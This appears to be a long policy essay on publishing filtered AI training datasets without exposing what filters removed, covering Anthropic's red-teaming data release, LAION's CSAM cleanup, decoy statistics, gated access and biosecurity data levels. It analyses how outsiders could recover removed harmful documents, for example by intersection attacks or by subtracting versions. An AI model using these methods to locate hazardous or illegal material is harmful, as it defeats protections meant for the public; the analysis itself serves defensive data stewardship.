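*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives Anthropic's reasons for releasing a sensitive dataset and lists the arguments for and against publication in an appendix. Anthropic had paid 324 people to try to make its models say harmful things, a practice called red teaming, which produced 38,961 conversations. Like a removed set, these conversations gather harmful material in one place, already scored.

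One reason to publish the red-teaming conversations was that the team expected other researchers to use them to build safety classifiers and study how attacks work. Researchers had already made wide use of a similar but smaller dataset. Few groups could afford to collect their own data, since the workers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the whole project at least ten times as much. The team also wanted to encourage developers to share what they learn from red teaming.

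Anthropic's researchers noted several risks of publishing the data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to attack systems already in use. Readers might find the conversations upsetting, and the filter for personal information might have missed some. The researchers also admitted that people might pick out "nasty examples" and give Anthropic bad press.

Anthropic released the conversations after removing those in which its filter had found personal information. Because it had never published the full set, nobody could compare the two versions to identify what was removed. Anthropic also published the search pattern the filter used.

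Ganguli and colleagues withheld the classifier that scored each conversation for harmlessness, and they don't explain why. But the dataset includes the scores, so anyone could train an imitation on tens of thousands of scored examples, which weakens whatever protection withholding the classifier gave.

Anthropic's list of harms also has no estimate of how likely each harm was, or of the dataset's marginal risk. But it is less than two pages long, and it lets readers see what Anthropic considered and disagree with particular points. A developer that decides to withhold a dataset could publish a similar list, so that outsiders would know whether the reason was danger, copyright, cost or embarrassment.

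### What the law requires

The main disclosure laws in the European Union and California require summaries of training data, not the data themselves.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

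Developers filling in the template name the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most content. They also describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, but they aren't asked for the amount removed or the error rate. Much hazardous scientific text is legal, so a developer could omit a filter for it from that description.

Regulators can see more because the Act also requires technical documentation that covers how the developer cleaned and filtered its data, and the Commission can ask for it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Ball and Hackemann suggest building on such duties so that independent auditors can examine the data too.

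California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. They must state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, though a sentence or two might be enough.

A paragraph like the one on Beam would therefore cover much of what both laws require in the public summary about filtering. Neither law applies to an organisation that publishes a dataset but offers no AI model or service, as LAION did with LAION-5B.

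### Which benefits need which release

The table treats each release separately, although with a public original, the filtered dataset or the complete filter also gives away the removed set.

| Benefit | Filtered dataset | Removed set | Filter | Are statistics enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a training run exactly | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Training new models on safer data | Needed, unless the filter and the original are available | Not needed | Can replace the filtered dataset if the original is available | No |
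| Finding harmful items that the filter missed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Finding particular harmless items that it removed | Not needed | Needed | Can recreate the removed set if the original is available | No |
| Testing the filter on other text | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Learning how much the filter removed, and which groups lost most | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if outsiders trust the developer |
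| Checking the developer's figures | Needed for recall | A random sample is enough for precision | Not needed | No |

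## Can the removed items be hidden among harmless ones?

A publisher can make removal labels less informative by also removing some harmless items as decoys. An outsider can still find everything that is missing, but can't be as sure that any one missing item is harmful. Statistical agencies do something similar when they blank out harmless figures to protect a sensitive one. Random decoys do little to hide the harmful items unless the publisher removes a large part of the harmless data, and some alternatives sacrifice less of it.

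### LAION's second release

LAION took its collection of image links, LAION-5B, offline on 19 December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in it. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. Deleting only the illegal links would have been unsafe, because anyone with an old copy could have identified those links by comparing the two versions.

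LAION spent the next eight months on a different repair. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation gave it about 16.2 million hashes of known or suspected illegal material, and David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, supplied about 3,000 more. LAION already had hashes of the images in its collection from earlier security work, so it could look for matches without opening any links. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matches and thinks more than half of these links were probably dead.

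In August 2024 LAION published two smaller versions under the name Re-LAION-5B. Neither contains the matched links, or the photos of children that Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported as a threat to the children's privacy. LAION also removed roughly 65 million other entries from one version and 176 million from the other, out of about 5.8 billion. It then invited people who still had the old collection to find the entries missing from the new one and delete them. LAION called this safe because any illegal material is "safely buried in the large pool of other irrelevant samples".

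Matched links make up about 1 in 29,000 entries in the smaller removal, compared with about 1 in 2.6 million in the original. That is about 90 times as common, but still very rare.

Decoys suit this kind of cleaning well, because someone who deletes every entry missing from the new version doesn't need to know which ones are illegal. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images, partly drawn from LAION's collection. The researchers kept only the LAION entries that also appear in the safer new version. This removed 1.29 million images, about 1% of their pool at that stage. To find the illegal links themselves, they would have needed hash lists that child-protection groups don't publish.

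The odds of 1 in 29,000 apply to an entry picked at random. They protect the links only if people can't tell which entries are more likely to be illegal. LAION reports no test of this in its announcement, and publishing one could help someone find the links.

The claim also depends on how hard the old collection is to get. On Hugging Face, a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled* appears in place of one old copy and directs visitors to the new version. But Aubin and colleagues list the old English-language part among their sources in 2026, so other copies probably survive.

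Dead links may protect the material better than any number of decoys, but they depend on websites deleting the images. LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 links to already known material were still live more than a year after it assembled the collection.

According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements but also wanted companies to withdraw the models that could still produce abuse images.

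LAION also suggested that organisations could share hash lists more widely if they mixed in vast numbers of irrelevant hashes. These would have to belong to real images on the web. Invented hashes would match nothing, so anyone who ran the padded list over a web crawl would find only images from the original list.

### How much cover random decoys give

In the invented collection of 100 million documents, 100,000 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 0.5% of the harmless ones. Suppose the publisher then adds random decoys until 10% of the harmless documents are gone:

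| | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 499,500 | 9,990,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 0.9% |
| Enrichment | 160 | 9 |
| Reading time to find ten harmful documents | 1 hour | 18 hours |

The publisher has given up a tenth of the useful data so that finding ten harmful documents in the removed set takes about two days instead of an hour. Finding ten in the original dataset would take four weeks, so searching the removed set still saves most of that time.

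A short calculation shows why decoys are so expensive. The odds that a document is harmful are the number of harmful documents divided by the number of harmless ones. If p is the share of harmful documents, the odds in the original are p / (1 − p). The filter removes a share r of the harmful documents and a share q of the harmless ones, so the odds in the removed set are pr / ((1 − p)q). Therefore

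odds in the removed set = (r / q) × odds in the original

Here r/q is 95% divided by 10%, so removal multiplies the odds by 9.5. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the collection or on how rare harmful documents are. A publisher can reduce it only by lowering r or raising q. Lowering r means leaving more harmful documents in the filtered dataset, which defeats the purpose of filtering. Raising q means removing more good data:

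| Factor by which removal raises the odds | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|
| 190 | 0.5% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 9.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 47.5% |
| 1 (removal reveals nothing) | 95% |

To keep the factor down to k, the publisher has to remove a share r/k of the harmless documents, where r is the share of harmful documents the filter catches. A safety filter has to catch nearly all of the harmful documents, so keeping the factor to 2 means removing nearly half of the harmless ones. If the filter only had to catch half of the harmful documents, removing a quarter of the harmless ones would be enough.

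### The same limit in surveys and databases

Survey researchers use a similar method, randomised response, to ask people whether they have done something they might not admit. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands tails and truthfully if it lands heads. A "yes" doesn't prove that someone did it, because about half of the people who didn't also say yes. The researcher can still estimate how many did. If 60% say yes, about 50% said so because they got tails, and the other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of people have done it.

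Removing a document is like answering "yes" in the survey. Everyone who has done the act in question says yes (r = 1), and so do half of the others (q = 0.5), so a "yes" doubles the odds that the person has done it. The survey loses some accuracy, which the researcher can make up by asking more people, but a publisher who copied the method would lose half of the harmless documents. Warner's original design also had some people who had done the act answer "no", which gave everyone more privacy. A safety filter can't do that without keeping harmful documents.

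*One-sided differential privacy* (Kotsogiannis, Doudalis and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to databases in which only some records are sensitive. Ordinary differential privacy protects all records equally, which makes the published data less accurate than necessary. But publishing every harmless record unchanged reveals which records are sensitive, because only those are missing.

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a building that tracks where people are. The only sensitive place is the smokers' lounge. If the system withholds Bob's location only when he is there, anyone who asks for it and gets no answer knows he is in the lounge. The team calls this an exclusion attack. Labels that mark removed items leak information in the same way.

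Their definition limits how much a missing record can reveal. Let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a database into a release. Take any database D that contains a sensitive record, and let D′ be the same database with that record replaced by any other. M satisfies one-sided differential privacy if, for every set of possible releases O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. When ε is close to zero, M would be almost as likely to produce the same release if the record had been harmless. The definition is one-sided because it covers only replacements of sensitive records.

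One procedure that meets the definition withholds every sensitive record and publishes each harmless one with probability 1 − e^(−ε). In the notation of the filter, r is 1 and q is e^(−ε), so r/q is e^ε, which is the decoy limit again. At ε = 1, the publisher can release about 63% of the harmless records, and a missing record's odds of being sensitive rise by a factor of 2.7. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces that factor to 1.1, but it also reduces the share of harmless records released to 9.5%.

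Losing that much data can be acceptable. Doudalis and colleagues trained classifiers on the records their procedure released, and the classifiers were nearly as accurate as ones trained without privacy protection. A publisher with far more text than its users can train on might accept losing a third of it.

But the guarantee does not allow for missed records, and every real filter misses some. It also limits only what the removal reveals beyond what outsiders already know, and if the dataset is a public web crawl, they can read the removed document.

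### Why cover wears off

If the publisher releases a new version of the dataset every few months and picks new decoys each time, an intersection attack quickly rules out most decoys, because they are missing from only one version while the harmful documents are missing from all of them. In the invented collection, precision rises from 0.9% after one release to 6% after two and 14% after three, close to the filter's 16% without decoys.

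Lee and Smith (2021) give the general rule in *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy*. If the publisher makes its random choices independently for each release, the odds that a record missing from all n releases is sensitive rise by a factor of e^(nε). The publisher can avoid this by choosing the decoys once and leaving the same ones out of every later version.

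Temporarily removing harmless items wouldn't conceal which items had been permanently removed from a dataset, because people keep the copies they download and could recognise a decoy when it came back in the next version. The method can work on social media. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Letheia, Concealing Content Deletion from Persistent Observers* (2017) describes a system that temporarily hides other posts so that observers can't tell whether a missing post is gone for good. In tests, it kept posts available 95% of the time while limiting the observer's precision in identifying deleted posts to 20%.

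Random decoys also fall evenly across a collection, while harmful documents tend to cluster on particular sites. Lee and Smith calculate how much one withheld record reveals about another that is related to it. Suppose the publisher removes all harmful documents and 10% of the harmless ones, so removal multiplies a page's odds of being harmful by 10. On an imaginary forum, let a be the chance that the next page is harmful if this one is, and b the chance if this one isn't. If the next page is missing too, the odds for this page rise by a further factor of

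(9a + 1) / (9b + 1)

If a is 50% and b is 0.1%, that is about 5.5. When both pages are missing, the odds for each are therefore about 55 times what they were in the original. More missing neighbours would raise them further.

### How outsiders can recognise decoys

Someone who knows how the publisher chose the decoys can ignore them. Suppose the publisher of the invented collection removes every document the filter flags and every document whose number ends in 7. An outsider who reads this rule in the documentation discards the removed documents whose numbers end in 7. That leaves 85,500 harmful documents and 449,550 harmless ones, so precision is 16% again. The publisher has lost about a tenth of the harmless data and protected only the harmful documents with numbers ending in 7.

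A secret random choice avoids this problem. But researchers like to publish code that reproduces their dataset exactly, and that code normally includes the seed, the number that determines all the program's random choices. Anyone with the seed can work out which documents are decoys.

An outsider who doesn't know how the publisher chose the decoys can still use another classifier to look for harmful documents in the removed set. With random decoys, the removed set has about 10 million documents, so classifying it takes about a tenth of the computing needed for the whole original dataset. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and flags 1% of the decoys, which are mostly about ordinary topics such as football and soup. It also flags half of the harmless documents that the publisher's filter removed by mistake, since these look more like harmful ones. The outsider would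 end up with about 430,000 documents, of which 20% are harmful.

If the outsider had run the same classifier over the whole original dataset, only 7% of the resulting list would have been harmful. So the removal labels still make the outsider's search easier, even with ten million documents missing.

### Decoys that resemble harmful documents

Decoys are harder to pick out when they look like the items they protect. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020) tested this on Twitter in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms*. People often delete tweets that could embarrass them, so others search deleted tweets for embarrassing material. The researchers proposed a service that would also delete volunteers' harmless tweets as decoys.

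The researchers simulated the searcher by training a language model to find damaging tweets among 4,028 deleted ones that paid workers had labelled. Its score, which combines precision and recall, was 75% without decoys, compared with 48% for random guessing. Adding one random decoy per damaging tweet lowered the score by only about 7 points. When the service instead chose decoys that the searcher's model was likely to mistake for damaging tweets, one decoy per damaging tweet lowered the score to about 45%.

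Minaei and colleagues also proved that if each damaging tweet has k decoys that resemble it perfectly, a searcher who picks one of the deleted tweets has on average at most a 1 in (k + 1) chance of picking a damaging one. They proved too that if the decoys never resemble the damaging tweets, a good enough classifier can separate them completely. Real cases fall between these extremes, and the most damaging tweets remain exposed because no harmless tweet looks like them.

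Research on decoy passwords supports the same conclusion. Some security researchers propose that websites store each user's password among several false ones, called honeywords, so that a thief who steals the list doesn't know which to use. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) concludes that the scheme is pointless if the thief can easily tell which password is real. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that generating close imitations can take millions of sample passwords, and often tens of millions. A dataset publisher has a harder job, because each decoy must be a real document from the original dataset.

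Where look-alikes exist, nine for each of the 95,000 removed harmful documents would come to 855,000 documents, less than 1% of the invented collection. That would lower precision to about 10% at best, which is still 100 times the share of harmful documents in the original. Because look-alikes cover the same subjects as the harmful documents they hide, the removed set would still reveal those subjects.

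Decoys work best when people can't tell whether a document is dangerous by reading it. Suppose chemists judge that only five of fifty poison recipes work. If the publisher also removes the other 45 as decoys, the removals won't reveal which five work, and few users will miss the 45 that don't.

The losses are also concentrated in a few subjects. Look-alikes for velthane recipes would include accident reports, safety manuals and advice on treating poisoning. These might make up less than 1% of the collection but most of its material on velthane.

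### Removing whole topics or sites

A publisher can go further and remove everything on a subject. Suppose the publisher of the invented collection removes all 20,000 documents that mention velthane. An outsider who compares the two versions to find what was removed gets the same documents as someone who searches the original for "velthane". One in a hundred of those documents contains instructions, so knowing what was removed helps the outsider find them no more than a keyword search would.

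This removes only 0.02% of the collection, but a model trained on the rest won't be able to answer questions about what velthane is or how to treat someone who has swallowed it. The publisher also needs to define the subject well, because documents that describe velthane only in slang would otherwise stay in.

Removing whole sites works in a similar way. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images from a list of websites that included well-known stock-photo companies, because of concerns about the source rather than about individual pictures. Outsiders therefore can't infer what a picture from one of these sites shows from the fact that it is missing. Removing a site hides harmful items well when the site is large and mostly harmless. But if a publisher removes a small forum devoted to poisons, outsiders can work out from the gap which forum to visit.

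### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also replace a harmful passage with a safer version. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite risky web text so that it explained the dangers or gave more context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

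The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which often weakens refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
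| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics articles | 20.0% |

Deleting all the risky text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never seen such material and hadn't learned how to respond. This test measures a model's willingness to help, but O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models not to know certain things, and rewriting is less suited to that. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses the same rewritten data, describes the aim as preserving useful facts while presenting the material as risky. A rewritten recipe for velthane would either keep the steps and remain dangerous, or lose them and be little better than a deletion.

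Rewriting alone doesn't hide anything. The old text of the recipe is still missing from the filtered dataset, and if the new text keeps the same web address, an outsider can easily see which document changed. The publisher can hide the harmful documents by rewriting harmless ones as well. This takes more computing but loses very little information, since a rewritten football report still describes the match. If the publisher rewrote half of the harmless documents, a change would only about double the odds that a document was harmful. But the new versions have to look alike. If only the harmful documents were rewritten to include warnings, the warnings would identify them just as removal labels would.

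Rewriting at this scale takes a lot of processor time. Aubin and colleagues gave every image in their dataset a new caption, so the fact that a caption changed reveals nothing about the image. Captioning took most of the project's 175,000 hours of processor time. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took 2,880 hours, though on different chips and different data.

Adding notes to documents can also reveal which ones are harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) keeps harmful documents in the training data and attaches a short reflection to each. It also attaches reflections to randomly chosen harmless documents, totaling the same amount of text, so that the model doesn't associate reflections only with harm. If someone published the data, these harmless documents would also act as decoys, without requiring any documents to be removed. They would offer only modest protection, because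 about half of the annotated text would be harmful, compared with 5.5% of the whole collection.

### Synthetic data, private sources and random samples

Some publishers fill gaps with synthetic (model-generated) data. About 13% of the images in MONET are synthetic, and Aubin and colleagues found that moderate amounts helped their image generator follow written descriptions. Like any replacements, these images don't hide which items the filter removed. An entirely synthetic dataset would hide them, because it would contain none of the original items. But it would depend on what the generating model has learned and repeat some of that model's mistakes. The publisher would also have to filter the output, as Aubin and colleagues did.

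Outsiders can't find the removed items by subtracting the filtered dataset from its sources if only the publisher has those sources. When a page is missing, they don't know whether the filter removed it or the publisher never collected it. Collecting or licensing new material costs money, and a private crawl hides removals less well if it covers almost the same pages as a public one. If the filtered dataset contains nearly all of a site's pages from the public crawl, the few missing pages stand out.

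Outsiders also can't check source data for mistakes if it is private. Human Rights Watch was able to find photos of 720 Australian and Brazilian children in LAION's collection, after examining less than 0.0001% of it, because the collection was public.

Publishing a random sample of the filtered dataset protects the removal labels very well. If the publisher of the invented collection releases a random tenth, most harmless documents are missing too, so a document's absence multiplies its odds of being harmful by only 1.1. With a 1% sample, the factor is 1.01. That sample would have about 994,000 documents, enough to study the mix of subjects and languages or to train a small model, but far too few to replace the full dataset. The protection lasts only while the publisher holds back the rest, because outsiders can recover the whole removed set once the other 99% is released.

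## Does restricting who may download the data solve the problem?

Under gated access, people can download a dataset only after they register, state a purpose or get approval. Whether this protects the removal labels depends on which file the publisher restricts, how strict the gate is and whether copies are already circulating.

### Which file to restrict

The original dataset is the filtered dataset and the removed set put together, so anyone who has two of the three can work out the third. The right file to restrict therefore depends on whether the original is already public:

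| Restricted file | If the original is already public | If only the publisher has the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Too late, because other people have copies | Prevents subtraction, so the filtered dataset can be public |
| Filtered dataset | Prevents subtraction, as long as the removed set, scores and filter are restricted too | Unnecessary for hiding the removed set |
| Removed set | Useless if the filtered dataset is public | Necessary, along with restricting the original |

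Anyone who can download both the original and filtered datasets can compare them to find what was removed. Restricting only the removed set therefore hides nothing from these people, even though that set looks the most dangerous of the three.

Restricting access to the original dataset works if the publisher has never released it. Anthropic, for example, published its red-teaming conversations only after filtering them and kept the unfiltered set private. With a public web crawl, anyone can already get the original, so the publisher has to restrict the filtered dataset, which honest users want most. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset from everyone, whereas restricting access would have let some of those users download it.

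But a single approved person can leak a copy. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, on purpose or through carelessness, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 approved people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87% with 200.

### Licences, registration and vetting

The lightest control is a licence, which lets anyone download the data but limits what they may do with it. Many people ignore these limits. MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photos of celebrities, came with a licence for non-commercial research only. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found 21 code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, and only three had kept that restriction. They also found developers on discussion sites assuming that data licences don't cover trained models, because, as one put it, "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

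LAION-5B's creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of it, and those products have millions of users. Someone looking for instructions for making a poison has even less reason to obey a licence.

Registration is slightly stricter. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can make visitors log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they see any files, as LAION does for Re-LAION-5B. The owner can also review each request by hand. In one case, Hugging Face's *Dataset Access Request*, applicants must first email the owner and state that their work is academic and non-commercial. Registration gives the publisher a list of people to contact if something is wrong with the data and may deter people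 who are merely curious, but applicants can use a false name unless somebody checks their details.

Vetting requires applicants to supply evidence. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, asks applicants for a training report, a referee who replies and preferably an institutional email address. These checks keep out most casual users, but not a determined person with a respectable job.

### The WMDP biology papers

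The biology papers that experts selected for WMDP are similar to a removed set, and researchers already share them under restricted access. The collection is meant for testing methods that make a model forget hazardous knowledge.

In 2024 anyone could download WMDP's test questions and most of its texts, but Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) directs readers to request the biology papers separately. The request form belongs to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Applicants give their name, email address, affiliations and collaborators, and academics also name the head of their research group. Applicants agree not to share the papers beyond the listed collaborators without permission.

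An applicant without an affiliation can enter "N/A". SecureBio also invites applicants to contact it if they haven't received the papers within 24 hours, which suggests that the check is usually quick. The form probably does more to record who has the papers than to keep people out.

The access terms may have changed since. A later version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), drops the form and links to a copy of the data on Hugging Face. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, a public list of these files, shows about 24,500 entries in that copy and an update in May 2025, but doesn't show whether downloaders still need approval. They may still need it, because Hugging Face's own access gate could replace the form.

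### Working inside a trusted research environment

Under all the controls described so far, the recipient downloads the data and the publisher has to trust them with it. In a trusted research environment, researchers instead send their code to run where the data is held, and they can take away only results that somebody has checked.

These environments usually follow a framework called the Five Safes, which breaks the decision about access into five parts:

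| Part | What the operator asks | Possible answer for a filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will this person follow the rules? | Identity checks, training and a signed agreement |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approval for a study of the filter's mistakes |
| Safe data | Does the project need all this detail? | Word counts instead of full documents, if they are enough |
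| Safe settings | Could someone take the data out? | An isolated computer without an internet connection |
| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal anything protected? | A check of every file before it leaves |

Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a filter removes more text in one dialect than in another. The linguist applies through a university, completes the training and writes a program that guesses each document's dialect. After testing it on made-up documents at home, the linguist logs in with a password and a second form of identification, then runs the program on the real data. The program produces a table showing what share of the documents in each dialect the filter removed. One row covers only two removed documents, so the checker asks the linguist to merge it with another row before releasing the table.

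Health researchers already analyze sensitive records inside secure environments. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States, and note that some environments keep a public log of every job that researchers run on real records. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, likewise lets researchers use data from a study of the 2020 US election only inside its secure system, and everyone on a project has to work in the same environment.

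Output checks matter especially for removal labels because the labels take up so little space. The filter removed 594,500 of the 100 million documents in the invented collection. A list of their record numbers would fit in less than 3 megabytes, and anyone with the public original could use it to recover every removed document. An operator therefore has to limit what leaves the environment even when a researcher asks only for numbers.

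Training a large model in such an environment is harder than producing a table. Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to require special computing clusters or partnerships with large cloud companies, and they would forbid researchers to take away the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. The rule for a filtered dataset can be less strict, because a model trained on it hasn't read the removed documents and its weights reveal little about which ones are missing. An operator could reasonably let researchers take such a model away, which would preserve much of the dataset's value to honest users.

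### Restricting pathogen data before publication

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls for new data about pathogens, before the data become public. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls of some kind at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model might learn from them:

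| Level | What a model might learn | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Everyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread, survive or cross to new species | Users with accredited identities | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
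| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect people more transmissible, severe or resistant to treatment | Users with approval for a specific use | The same, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered viruses with pandemic potential worse than known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, with further identity checks and records of where the data came from |

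At the upper levels, the operator would also plant convincing fake records that honest projects are unlikely to need. Opening one would set off an alarm. The fakes would need careful design because a researcher who used one by mistake could get a wrong result.

The rules would cover only newly created data, so no one would have to try to recall data that people have already copied. For example, a laboratory that measures how thousands of mutations affect a virus could restrict the measurements before anyone else had a copy. The rules would not help a publisher whose original dataset is a public web crawl.

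The levels assume that models need such measurements to gain the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If large amounts of public sequence data turn out to be enough to give models these abilities, they would have to revise the scheme. The Evo 2 experiments support the narrower claim that leaving out virus data weakens a model at virus tasks.

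A serious objection is that controls like these might have slowed the response to COVID-19. Scientists posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine designers began using it within days. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request.

Their proposal would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. At other times, scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules, so that a local committee wouldn't have to guess whether an experiment counts as dangerous. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification. Most biological data would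 stay at BDL-0.

These provisions answer much of the objection but leave two gaps. Somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and data may be most useful in the first weeks, before that decision. The exemption also comes too late for preparatory research, such as the years of work on related coronaviruses that vaccine designers relied on in 2020. Secure access doesn't have to be slow, though, since the COVID Cohort Collaborative used an enclave during the pandemic.

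The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has a managed-access framework that applies a similar idea to biological AI tools, matching the conditions for using a tool to the risk it poses. Some organisations already do something like this. Scientists who want to use Biohub's platform with restricted sequences apply through its *Request for Research Access* form, and a review can take up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* admits only vetted organisations, which have to describe their proposed uses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw access later, but a publisher can't do either after sending someone a dataset. The BDL scheme therefore needs trusted research environments at its upper levels.

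### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Gating a dataset after publishing it openly does little about the copies that already exist. Peng and colleagues studied how researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus, after their creators withdrew both in 2019. They sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or versions made from it. Among the sampled papers from 2020, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M.

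The blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and came out after June 2019. Many appeared at leading conferences, so the problem wasn't limited to obscure or careless users. Most of the papers used derived versions, such as cropped images prepared by others for particular tasks. The research team couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

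The withdrawals were also confusing. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave people with copies no reason to stop using them. The withdrawal also took down the official page with the licence, which had prohibited passing the data on. Clear notices might have persuaded more researchers to stop, since most weren't trying to evade anything. The counts don't show how many did stop.

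More recent cases follow the same pattern. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes work by Sasha Luccioni, Frances Corry and others that traced six popular datasets still in use after their withdrawal. The guide calls them "zombie datasets" and warns that they can persist inside other datasets. In July 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3, a collection of about 191,000 copyrighted books, offline. Copies had already spread by then, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*.

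Illegal images can go unnoticed in a dataset for years. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that developers use to train nudity detectors, had been available since June 2019. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity that helped check LAION-5B, announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had found illegal images in NudeNet. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, they included more than 120 images of identified or known victims, and over 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset.

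Leaked passwords and access keys give some idea of how quickly records spread from one dataset to another. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding them, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face in 2026. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different keys that still worked, 44% of which appeared in more than one dataset. One key, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot conversation, was in 1,131 datasets. Its owner can make every copy useless by cancelling the key, but the author of a hazardous document has no similar way to disable the copies.

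### Secret blocklists that leaked

Restricting a list from the start works better, but the list can still leak. In the 2000s, several governments had internet providers block websites on secret lists, mainly to stop access to CSAM. Such a list, like removal labels, points to harmful material and records somebody's judgement about it.

*Lists of allegedly illegal websites always leak*, from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes three such lists that became public within about a month around the end of 2008. They came from Denmark (3,863 entries), Thailand (1,203 entries) and Finland. York's *Secret Censorship in Denmark* (2008) reports that Wikileaks published the whole Danish list, including many sites that really did contain abuse material. Wikileaks could have published only the entries it thought were mistakes.

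An Australian list followed in March 2009. The government denied that it was the communications regulator's blacklist, but Gelineau (2009), in *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*, found that it included a dentist's office, whose manager said the regulator had confirmed the listing. The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) thought the leaked list was probably the official one with some additions. EFA pointed out in *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* that the regulator had supplied its blacklist to makers of filtering software, and that people had reported extracting a matching list from one product. A publisher who puts a secret word list or classifier inside software that others run takes a similar risk.

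EDRi's headline goes too far, because the press doesn't report on lists that stay secret. A leaked list can also lose its value. Childlight's *Searchlight 2025 Study H Technical Notes* (2025) mentions a 2010 leak that showed many blocked sites had closed or no longer held abuse material. But text in a public crawl remains available after the original website has gone, because the archive keeps a copy.

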